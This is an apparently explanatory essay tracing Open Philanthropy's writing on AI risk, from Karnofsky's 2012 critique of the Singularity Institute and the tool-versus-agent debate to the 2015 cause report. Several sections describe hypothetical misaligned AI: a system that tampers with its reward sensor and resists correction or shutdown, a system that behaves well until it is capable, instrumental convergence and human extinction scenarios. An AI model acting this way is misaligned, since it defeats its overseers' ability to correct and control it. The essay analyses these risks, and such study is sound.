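# Open Philanthropy's public writing on AI risk, from the 2015 cause report to Coefficient Giving

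## The funder and the ideas its writing rests on

Open Philanthropy is a large American funder that has paid for work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) since 2015. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a series of texts published between 2015 and 2023, the funder and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that AI deserved attention because very powerful systems might arrive within decades, they could do great harm as well as great good, and hardly anyone was working to prevent the harm.

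### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007. It researches charities for donors of all sizes and recommends the ones with strong evidence behind them. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, recounts how Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell. In 2011 GiveWell set up a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that was free to consider any kind of giving in any field. That year it also teamed up with Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz.

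Tuna gave the donors' account in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University. She and Moskovitz had a lot of money and no fixed idea of where it should go. Most people told them to follow their passions, which didn't help them much. So they hired no staff for their foundation, Good Ventures, and worked with GiveWell to build a research operation that other donors could use too. They have now given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures.

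In August 2014 the joint project became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that "open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about its own work. The project was then only a brand with a website, and its staff were still part of GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became legally independent on 1 June 2017. By then, Karnofsky wrote, some grantees had misunderstood what the project was looking for because they associated it with GiveWell's standards of evidence. He also didn't want the project's more debatable work to damage GiveWell's reputation for being thorough and fairly uncontroversial.

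Open Philanthropy published its first AI texts while it was still part of GiveWell. GiveWell hosted its own copy of the 2015 report, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, with a warning that the research behind it fell short of the standard for GiveWell's normal recommendations.

### The main texts

- **11 August 2015:** the cause report, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief first look at whether the problem deserved more study.
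- **4 April 2016:** *Hits-Based Giving*, on why a funder should put up with many failures.
- **6 May 2016:** Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industry did.
- **6 May 2016:** Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled *The Philanthropic Opportunity*, the argument for making AI a priority.
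- **6 September 2016:** *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky's account of how his own views had moved.
- **2020 and 2021:** long forecasting reports by the funder's researchers, chiefly Ajeya Cotra on when such AI might come and Tom Davidson on what it might do to economic growth.
- **From June 2021:** the "most important century" series, on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes.
- **2022 and 2023:** further posts by Karnofsky and Cotra on how AI could go wrong, and Karnofsky's advice to readers on what to do about it.

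These texts represent the funder's views to different degrees. The organisation published the cause report under its name alone and called it a "shallow investigation", its term for a quick survey of a problem. The public argument for prioritising AI came only in May 2016, in posts that Karnofsky signed. He described his views as fairly but not perfectly representative of those of the staff working on the subject. The 2021 series appeared on a personal blog, Cold Takes, rather than as an official document, and the blog's *About (+highlights)* page includes the line "All opinions are my own."

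In October 2024, Open Philanthropy listed its staff's key writings on AI. It included the series but described it as work Karnofsky had done outside his job. In the same list, the funder said it has no institutional view on AI, since its staff and grantees often disagree.

The blog was closely tied to Karnofsky's employer, though. In the acknowledgements to Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he claims almost no originality and credits years of conversation with others and in-depth analyses by a research team at Open Philanthropy. Many of the posts summarize longer studies by other people. The series and the funder's reports rest mostly on the same evidence, so their agreement adds little support for their conclusions.

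### Who the readers were

Open Philanthropy meant its research for a few very rich donors, but its blog posts first appeared on GiveWell's blog, whose readers were used to charity reviews with public, checkable evidence. Some of those readers already cared about AI. The cause report mentions that GiveWell's staff had been talking for years with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit working on AI risk, partly because GiveWell's audience kept showing an interest in it. Many readers and many of the staff, including Karnofsky, also belonged to the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

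Writing for AI researchers required more care. Karnofsky feared that raising the alarm would lead to bad press coverage and then premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed regulation would refuse to discuss the risks at all. Before publishing the May 2016 posts, he and his colleagues requested 35 conversations with researchers they didn't know well, looking for sceptics in particular, and got 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers whom they suspected of being sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably underrepresented sceptics.

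Karnofsky spent more than 70 hours on the two posts but still called them only a broad outline of the funder's thinking. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that much of the case rested on long private conversations with experts, which he couldn't reproduce for the public. Outsiders never saw the full argument, so they offered little useful criticism, and the funder came to rely on specialists for it. He also wrote with two opposite complaints in mind, that the funder was anti-technology and alarmist, and that it was besotted with technology and overconfident. These complaints help explain much of the hedging in the 2016 posts.

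Writing for general readers came later, with Karnofsky's 2021 series, which assumes no background in AI and came out as blog posts, audio, a PDF and an e-book. The moderators of LessWrong, a forum where people had argued about AI risk for years, reposted the series with his permission, and one of them suggested it might be the most compelling write-up of its kind. The Effective Altruism Forum also carried it, as *The Most Important Century*. The subject was already familiar on both forums, so the reposts are better evidence that the series became a standard reference among people interested in AI risk than that it reached the public.

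Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy, her heart was in global health and she didn't fully feel her colleagues' urgency about AI. That changed because she watched AI progress year after year and trusted the people closest to it, not because any single argument persuaded her.

### Three tests for a cause

Coefficient Giving chooses which problems to work on before it chooses charities. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* treats the choice of problem as a donor's most important decision, because someone who gives to schools on account of one inspiring teacher may choose very good schools and still help far less than the same money could have elsewhere. It compares problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability.

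Importance depends on how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly. Lead poisoning scores high because it kills so many people. Coefficient Giving (2025) estimated around 1 million deaths a year, while the funder's page on choosing causes gives more than 1.5 million. The number is evidently uncertain, but on either figure lead is one of the world's major causes of death.

A problem is neglected when others put few resources into it. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis, but research on it receives over $80 billion a year, compared with $800 million for tuberculosis. Cancer research therefore gets roughly twelve times as much money per death, which is a reason to think the next dollar would go further on tuberculosis.

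A problem is tractable if more money or effort would achieve something. In Bangladesh, for example, a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric. The authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that lead in people's blood had dropped by roughly 30%.

The three tests stand in for cost-effectiveness, and they can mislead. Tuna pointed out that a problem may be neglected because it is hard to make progress on, in which case the lack of other funders is a warning. The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses a version of the same tests, and its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* cautions that applying them informally can mean counting one consideration twice.

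The funder also now gives more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, because it has seen apparently hopeless causes become tractable after a few years. Its favourite example is the campaign to let American cities build more housing, which it backed after earlier reform efforts had repeatedly failed. The campaign has since won major changes to the law in California and to zoning in New York. This change in weighting favours causes like AI. By May 2016 Karnofsky had long thought AI risk important and neglected, but his biggest reservation was whether anyone could do anything useful about it yet.

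### Expected value and hits-based giving

The funder compares safe and risky projects by their expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates this with two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected number of deaths prevented by the second grant is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, so the funder would rate the two as equally good.

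With a real grant, nobody knows that the chance of success is 10%. It could as easily be 1%, which would make the second grant only a tenth as good as the first. Coefficient Giving says it suspects that its models and intuitions err towards optimism more often than pessimism, and it treats this as a practical reason to sometimes prefer the safer option. This matters most for causes with almost no data for estimating the odds, such as AI risk in 2016.

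Karnofsky built an approach to philanthropy on this idea in the original *Hits-Based Giving*, which Open Philanthropy published a month before the AI posts. He borrowed the logic of venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures, and said the funder would back work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible gain was large enough. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who by one historian's account was the only funder of crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill. Another was the Rockefeller Foundation, whose money for crop research helped set off the Green Revolution, the rise in harvests that people credit with saving over a billion lives.

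The obvious weakness of examples like these is that people remember the bets that succeeded. Karnofsky raised the problem of survivorship bias himself, in a footnote, and replied that he hadn't picked his cases from a huge field. That helps a little, but it doesn't show how many equally bold donors achieved nothing.

For readers who came from GiveWell, the more startling part was the essay's list of good habits that the funder would give up. It would not insist on strong evidence or a high chance of success. It would listen to experts without deferring to them, and it would not expect to justify every decision fully in writing. Karnofsky reasoned that an idea backed by solid evidence and expert agreement has probably already been funded, so these habits would screen out the biggest successes.

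He accepted that a brilliant bet and a foolish one can look much alike from outside. He wrote that the funder would often seem overconfident and underinformed, and would run some real risk of being so. His safeguards were to look for the best counter-arguments, to tell whoever made the decision about personal connections, and to have key staff understand the main issues for themselves. These all operate inside the organisation, so they give the public little help in checking a particular bet. A failed grant doesn't show whether the bet was a good one, because many failures are to be expected under this approach.

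### Global catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy classed AI as a global catastrophic risk, alongside pandemics. It defined these as risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, ranging from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to human extinction (quoted in Beckstead, 2015, *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*).

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, 3 to 5% of everyone alive, but for the most part it doesn't seem to have threatened the progress of civilisation. Beckstead, who worked on these risks at the funder, was thinking of something larger, such as a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions.

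Beckstead thought humanity would probably recover from a catastrophe short of extinction, but that recovery was far from assured. He was arguing against people who cared only about extinction because they expected humanity to recover eventually from anything less. Historians disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened, and the world has almost no experience of disasters on this scale, so nobody can be confident that progress would resume. Since lesser catastrophes are also much more probable than extinction, he guessed that the two threaten the long-term future to a roughly similar degree. AI was a possible exception, as the one danger on his list where extinction might not be so much less likely than a smaller disaster.

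### Machine learning, reward and misalignment

Most modern AI comes from machine learning. Programmers build a program containing a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than writing out rules for the task. A training process then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the program's score on a chosen measure. The result is called a model. "Deep learning" is machine learning with neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple arithmetic. "Compute" is the amount of calculation all this takes.

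In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward, a number the system receives as it acts. Karnofsky used a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games to explain this to lay readers. The program's reward was the game score, and it became very good at many of the games by learning which controller moves raised the score.

A far more capable system that acts in the real world might find that the surest way to a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then stop anyone from fixing the sensor or switching the system off. That would be a correct solution by the terms of its training, but it would also be a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that differ from the ones its makers intended. This can happen without the system misunderstanding anyone. The cause report explicitly describes the danger as a powerful system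 pursuing, with great intensity, the precise but flawed goal that people gave it. Karnofsky added that tests might not reveal the problem, because a system could behave well until it was capable enough, and knew enough about the world, to find this strategy.

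## How the author changed his mind, 2007 to 2016

Before Karnofsky made AI a priority, he spent several years arguing against giving money to the best-known charity working on it, the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He first met its supporters in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell.

From the start, he accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. In a post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he also wrote that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

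### The case against the Singularity Institute

People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute. On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky answered them on LessWrong with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell didn't plan to recommend it.

The institute feared that an artificial general intelligence, a computer vastly more intelligent than people, would reshape the world to suit some goal. Most possible goals leave no room for what humans value, so the institute wanted to work out in advance how to give the machine a "Friendly" goal. Karnofsky thought this plan was dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent people with the most relevant experience had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers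 sometimes prove that a scheme is secure and then find that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong.

He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant. The institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to a generally intelligent machine, he argued, but specialised programs might transform the world first and give people far better ways to think about the problem. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had raised a similar doubt in a 2011 phone call with Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited, Amodei said the institute's concepts were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to whatever happened.

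Karnofsky thought the institute's scenario was unlikely, but he expected a catastrophe if anyone switched on an all-powerful machine that acted on its own. That expectation would matter more once he began to take such machines seriously.

Much of the post was about the institute's competence. It had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to test its abilities, for example by developing commercial products. Its supporters believed they were unusually rational but had little success in the outside world to support this. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become its executive director in November 2011, read a draft and agreed with many of these complaints. In a comment he listed his reforms, such as a donor database, a strategic plan and regular checks on the bank accounts, and admitted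 that many of them came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's main proposal was that people could build AI to advise instead of act. Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes, scores them on factors like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it. Karnofsky called software like this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out the action it selects.

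Agents and tools both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. An agent then performs A, while a tool describes A to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can leave out the instruction to act. He argued that nearly all existing software allowed this, so people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool too. He also thought a tool would have no goal of its own, and so no reason to trick anyone, and that people could use it for safe experiments before they built any agent.

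Karnofsky had tried out the idea on Tallinn a year earlier, and in their emails they disagreed about how long a tool would stay a tool. Tallinn pointed out that anyone could connect the tool to a trivial "master" program that queried it for the best action and then carried that action out. He imagined a program that repeatedly queried the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless someone connects the two, which is neither easy nor tempting.

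The fullest public reply came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he accepted that an advising system might turn out to be the best design but denied that it was simple or obviously safe. A driver can check a suggested route on a map, he argued, but if an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people couldn't tell by inspecting the sequence whether the protein would fold as promised.

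Asking for plans that people understand creates a new problem, because the system must then choose explanations partly for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and leaves the forecast accurate.

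Yudkowsky also disputed that most software only advises people. Human approval is often not worth requiring. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, factory robots move without waiting for approval, and trading programs place orders faster than a person could approve them.

The two men went on arguing in the comments about whether people could understand an advanced system. Karnofsky expected programmers to build displays that explained its reasoning, as they had for maps. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in a million-dollar competition to predict which films Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could work out why it recommended a particular film.

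By 2016 Karnofsky had abandoned much of this position. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that deep learning made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers. He still saw some potential in tools, but he saw a greater risk that the approach would be infeasible.

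In 2026, Tallinn's objection looks like the best of the replies. A language model by itself only produces text, which makes it a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It becomes an agent when a fairly short program runs that text as computer commands and feeds back the results. AI companies now build such programs themselves and train their models to work inside them, because customers want finished work as well as advice. In 2012 Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but he treated this as shortsighted greed, to be stopped by security measures.

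He was partly right about the order of events, since chatbots that mostly gave advice came first and were very useful. Users can also make an agent ask permission before it acts, which preserves some of the safety he had in mind. But every request takes up a person's time, so users are always tempted to let the agent act without asking, much as Yudkowsky's point about cost would suggest.

### Pascal's mugging

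Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that the weakness of its arguments and staff hardly mattered, because even a tiny chance of saving humanity would make it a good investment. He saw this as a form of Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a number of victims so large that paying has the higher expected value.

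Karnofsky answered in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that a rough estimate should count for less than a solid one. He compared a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, which is clearly the better bet. The website BeerAdvocate handles this problem by scoring every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the average rating of 3.66 stars. The new restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97, by that formula, and the older one about 4.70.

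He applied the same reasoning to good deeds. Suppose experience suggests that the value of your possible actions follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. Someone then estimates that an action is worth X, but so roughly that the error has a standard deviation of X. The standard method weights each figure by one divided by the square of its spread, so the adjusted value is (0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²), which simplifies to X / (X² + 1). This is about 0.1 when X is 10 but only about 0.001 when X is 1,000, so an ungrounded claim deserves less weight the more extravagant it is.

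The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that an estimate's error grows with the size of the claim, so the formula is no objection to a large estimate backed by good evidence. The second is that the good done by different actions follows a bell curve, which makes it practically impossible for one action to do a thousand times more good than is typical. Hits-based giving depends on a few such actions. If they are merely rare, a huge claim should be discounted less.

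The objection also did not apply to the institute's leaders, since, as Karnofsky acknowledged in 2012, they rejected the "even a tiny chance" argument too. He later found that they generally expected to show that the key events were at least 1% or 10% likely, and his own 2016 case for working on AI risk relied on probabilities of that size.

### Why no experts seemed worried

Karnofsky's September 2016 post summarised a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. There he recalled that what had weighed on him most was that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments. When GiveWell (2011) raised this in an interview, the institute's staff replied that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and found none.

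In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any important subject probably had experts, so he instead took the silence to mean that the experts on this one had strong counter-arguments but weren't bothering to engage. The tool idea was his best guess at what they were thinking.

He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risks.

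The biggest shift came with *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on what might happen if machines became much more intelligent than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out and found much the same message as the institute's, put more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it attracted a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. He saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own about tools, and friends in the field gave him the impression that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

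In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Karnofsky thought the open letter that followed was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom. But reports from the meeting helped convince him that the strong hidden counter-arguments he had imagined didn't exist.

He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The risks mix technical and social questions, are not directly linked to any recognisable near-term problem, and do not belong to any particular branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and the institute's staff.

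### What the missing experts can show

If computer scientists had studied the case for AI risk and few had endorsed it, that would be good evidence of a flaw, but if they had never studied it, their silence would not be evidence either way. Karnofsky's discovery therefore removed a reason for doubt without adding a reason for concern. It changed his view a great deal because he had found the basic logic plausible since 2007 and had held back largely out of deference to experts. It also suggested that the problem was neglected, which is one of the funder's three tests but has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

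Karnofsky's positive evidence was Russell's agreement and the weakness of the published criticisms. This evidence has some value, but less than it would in a mature field. Researchers new to Bostrom's arguments hadn't had long to find any mistakes, and Karnofsky, a layman in computer science, was judging their replies himself.

The lack of a field is also a reason to be less sure of the case for concern, because no established group of outside experts was checking it. People who devote years to a danger usually already believe in it, so it is only weak evidence for the case that Bostrom and the institute's staff had thought about AI risk the longest. Karnofsky had also grown closer to their circle. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's research institute in Oxford, but Karnofsky considered his changing social life a fairly minor influence.

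He might have seen sooner that deferring to computer scientists was a problem. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a LessWrong post, quotes his view that he and Tallinn disagreed more about philosophy and how people would use AI than about computer science. If so, computer scientists had no special authority over the points in dispute, and he should have given their silence less weight in 2012.

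### Simple arguments with surprising conclusions

This also changed how Karnofsky judged simple, logical arguments that led to startling conclusions. He used to distrust them because he thought anyone's unaided reasoning was extremely unreliable, and that good ideas mostly came from trying something, seeing how it went and adjusting. By 2016 he thought such arguments deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw in them.

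History had helped to persuade Karnofsky. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who pioneered utilitarianism, used simple logic to reach moral conclusions that many people found repugnant. He called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. Karnofsky would have expected such reasoning to produce many views that look badly misguided today, but he hadn't come across obvious examples among Bentham's views.

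Survivorship bias is a problem here too, as it was for the examples in *Hits-Based Giving*. People also judge Bentham by values that are common partly because his causes won. Karnofsky tried to correct for the bias by looking up famous scientists' mistakes outside the subjects that made them famous, and he found fewer than he expected. But famous scientists are already selected for having been right about something important.

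An argument may also have no visible flaw because few qualified people have looked for one, which is how Karnofsky described the state of AI risk. His argument about tools is an example. It was simple, friends in technical fields often found it intuitive, and he had heard no convincing answer to it after long discussions with the institute's supporters. But it relied on a weak assumption about how programmers would build AI, which he gave up only after learning more about deep learning and reinforcement learning.

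He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical, and he wanted a thorough investigation before taking serious action. For AI, that investigation began in January 2014 with the work behind the cause report. The funder paused this work to wait for the Puerto Rico conference.

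## The 2015 cause report

Open Philanthropy resumed its investigation after the Puerto Rico conference and published its cause report in August 2015. The report covers the problem, what a donor could do about it, who else was working on it, and what Open Philanthropy should look into next.

### A shallow investigation

According to a note on GiveWell's copy, staff usually worked on surveys of this kind for a fixed time and then stopped, even if questions remained. The bar for further study was low, and the word "plausible" appears repeatedly in the report.

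The staff acknowledged in a footnote that their comparison of humans with other animals gave their impressions and that they hadn't documented the facts. They also wrote that they couldn't easily summarise their reasons for two of their most important judgments, which were that nobody clearly knew how to build an advanced AI agent without these dangers, and that machine learning was better at acquiring knowledge than values. Those reasons came from reading and many informal conversations.

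Much of the expertise came from two scientific advisers: Amodei, who then worked for the Chinese internet company Baidu, and Jacob Steinhardt, a PhD student in computer science at Stanford. The funder also published notes from conversations with three senior computer scientists, including Russell. This was enough to decide what to study next, but a weak basis for convincing anyone else. The current copy of the report includes a warning that the funder's thinking has since changed.

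### How people might lose control

Open Philanthropy thought people might build machines this century that could do many or even all of the mental tasks humans do. It cited Müller and Bostrom's survey of AI researchers, many of whom saw a substantial chance that within 10 to 40 years machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

The report took its account of the main danger from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It quoted a passage in which Bostrom argues that the first machine far more intelligent than people might get so far ahead that it could shape the future by itself. Such a machine could have almost any goal, even calculating the digits of pi, because an intelligent machine need not share human values. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Almost any goal would also give the machine reasons to gather resources and remove threats to itself, which he calls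 instrumental convergence. Humans are possible threats, and their bodies contain useful atoms, so humanity could quickly become extinct even if the machine bore it no ill will.

Bostrom offered two deliberately simple illustrations. In one, an AI runs a factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips. In the other, an AI has the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It turns the solar system into computing material, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. (Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.)

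Open Philanthropy used the two scenarios to show that a modest-sounding goal can have no natural stopping point, since there is always another paperclip to make. It didn't expect either scenario to happen. It called Bostrom's argument highly speculative but gave its own reasons for finding it plausible.

The report's argument began with humans' power over other species. In a short time by geological standards, humans have gained so much power over the rest of life that the welfare of many animals depends on what people want. Intelligence probably made this possible. If machines became much more capable than people, human welfare could likewise come to depend on the machines' goals, and people could suffer simply because they were competing with machines for resources.

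The difference in intelligence might not need to be large. Evolution had relatively little time to improve on the brains of humans' recent ancestors, so the gain may have been small on some absolute scale, yet it turned a mammal with little effect on the planet into one that has transformed it. The argument is suggestive, but nobody has such a scale. Accumulated knowledge must also explain a good deal of the change, since people with much the same brains as ours lived as hunter-gatherers for most of human history. But a machine that could read everything people have written would start with much of that knowledge.

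Engineers usually make technology safe by trial and error, and Steinhardt gave two reasons this might fail for AI. A system that learns from experience and runs much faster than a human brain could change before anyone had learned to manage the previous version. It would also act in far too many situations to test. Engineers can be fairly sure a bridge is safe by measuring the strength of its materials, because it has only a few simple jobs, mainly to stay standing, but they have no equivalent measurement for a machine that does almost everything.

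Steinhardt also worried about systems that nobody understands. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden plunge in American share prices. If governments and companies let similar software make their major decisions, people might gradually lose the ability to intervene. This could happen without a single dominant machine or a sudden jump in intelligence.

The last step was that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring suitable goals. Steinhardt thought this imbalance was fundamental. Wrong predictions give a system a chance to correct its false beliefs, but a system with bad values can predict everything perfectly, so it may never encounter evidence that its values are bad. By default, then, machines might become highly capable before anyone knew how to give them good goals.

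### Weapons and social control

Open Philanthropy also worried about people using advanced AI as a weapon or to control others. Even without much further progress, governments could use machine learning to search vast amounts of surveillance data. Steinhardt warned that as cars and other devices went online, a small group could use AI to hack many of them and turn them into weapons.

He expected the spread of AI to be much harder to control than that of nuclear weapons, because AI needs no particular raw material. This prediction has held up less well, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and the United States began restricting exports of those chips to China in 2022. But anyone can copy a finished model once its developer releases it for download.

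The largest fear was about war, where an AI system might improve or even take over the management and strategy of a country's armed forces. If one country expected a rival to acquire such a system, that alone could destabilise relations between them, including nuclear deterrence. Amodei told the funder that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, though also one of the hardest to address.

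Open Philanthropy thought risks of this kind might matter as much as losing control of AI, and noted that the organisations most active in the field had not focused on them. It attributed this judgment to conversations with Amodei and gave little argument for it. Still, this part of the case needs fewer assumptions than the part about losing control. People have often used new technology against each other, so a reader could reject everything in Bostrom's book and still accept this part.

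### Doubts and critics

The funder listed several ways its main argument could fail. Nobody knew when such machines would arrive. Narrower systems, perhaps ones that only analysed scientific papers and suggested experiments, could transform the world first and change the nature of the risks. People might also build useful tools long before agents, as Karnofsky had argued in 2012.

Even a very intelligent machine with a bad goal might not take over. There could be limits to what extra intelligence can achieve, although Open Philanthropy doubted this. The machine might also hack itself to set its reward to the maximum and do nothing else of consequence. Progress to superhuman ability could also be slow. Chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

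Open Philanthropy concluded that extreme uncertainty, plausible risks and enormous stakes together favoured preparing. This is expected-value reasoning, but Open Philanthropy never said how probable it thought a catastrophe was, so readers couldn't tell whether "plausible" meant one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

For the opposing case, the report referred readers to a discussion on Edge.org, a website where scientists and other intellectuals debate ideas. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), who opened the discussion, argued in *The Myth Of AI* that talk of superhuman machines was a kind of religion that distracted people from real harms. Translation software, for example, depends on examples from millions of human translators, but people who think of it as an independent intelligence overlook these translators, who aren't paid for their examples. He also imagined cheap drones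 that could kill people, and thought society should concentrate on the drones because it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI controlled them.

Other contributors criticized the fear of AI more directly. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought people who feared AI were projecting the psychology of domineering males onto machines. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the fear was based on Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips. The writer Kevin Kelly couldn't see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable.

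The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that its forecasts didn't rest on Moore's law and that its concern was instrumental convergence, not a lust for power. MIRI answered Kelly's puzzle by saying that a machine would protect its goal from alteration because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it still has it later.

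Russell, who also took part in the discussion, gave a more mathematical version of the argument. If a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be terrible if people care about one of those. Open Philanthropy agreed with him that many of the critics had answered weak arguments and ignored the strong ones.

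That was a fair reply to Pinker, Smolin and Kelly. It works less well against Lanier, whose point about drones doesn't depend on machines having evil intentions. MIRI answered him only in a footnote, by comparing his view to the idea that humans rule the planet because of their bodies rather than their intelligence. That is a good answer if the danger is a machine clever enough to find its own ways to act, but Lanier's advice still makes sense if the danger is people with weapons.

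The discussion was also a poor test of whether better objections existed, because Edge had asked for comments of up to 500 words and MIRI suspected that some contributors hadn't had time to read Bostrom's book. Open Philanthropy said it had also looked hard for objections elsewhere, including by contacting senior computer scientists. But for a fuller treatment, it recommended a collection compiled by Muehlhauser, a GiveWell research analyst who had recently led MIRI and who disagreed with the critics.

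### What to make of the experts' silence

Many leading AI researchers had signed the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference. The letter called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial" and linked to a long document on research priorities, where loss of control was one topic among many. Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the signatories meant to endorse work on loss of control. It reasoned that an endorsement would be a reason to take the danger more seriously, but that signing without engaging with the question would also be concerning, because people well placed to examine the danger might be failing to do so.

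An argument deserves suspicion if opposite facts would lead to the same conclusion, because people could then raise their estimate of a danger without looking at the evidence. A lack of engagement, like the silence that had puzzled Karnofsky, is better evidence of neglect than of danger.

The funder also left out the possibility that a researcher had thought about loss of control, doubted it, and signed because most of the letter was about other things. Few people would publish a disclaimer about one topic that appeared in a linked document. That document quoted a 2008–09 expert panel that was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, but still wanted more research. Those experts had considered at least part of the argument without becoming alarmed.

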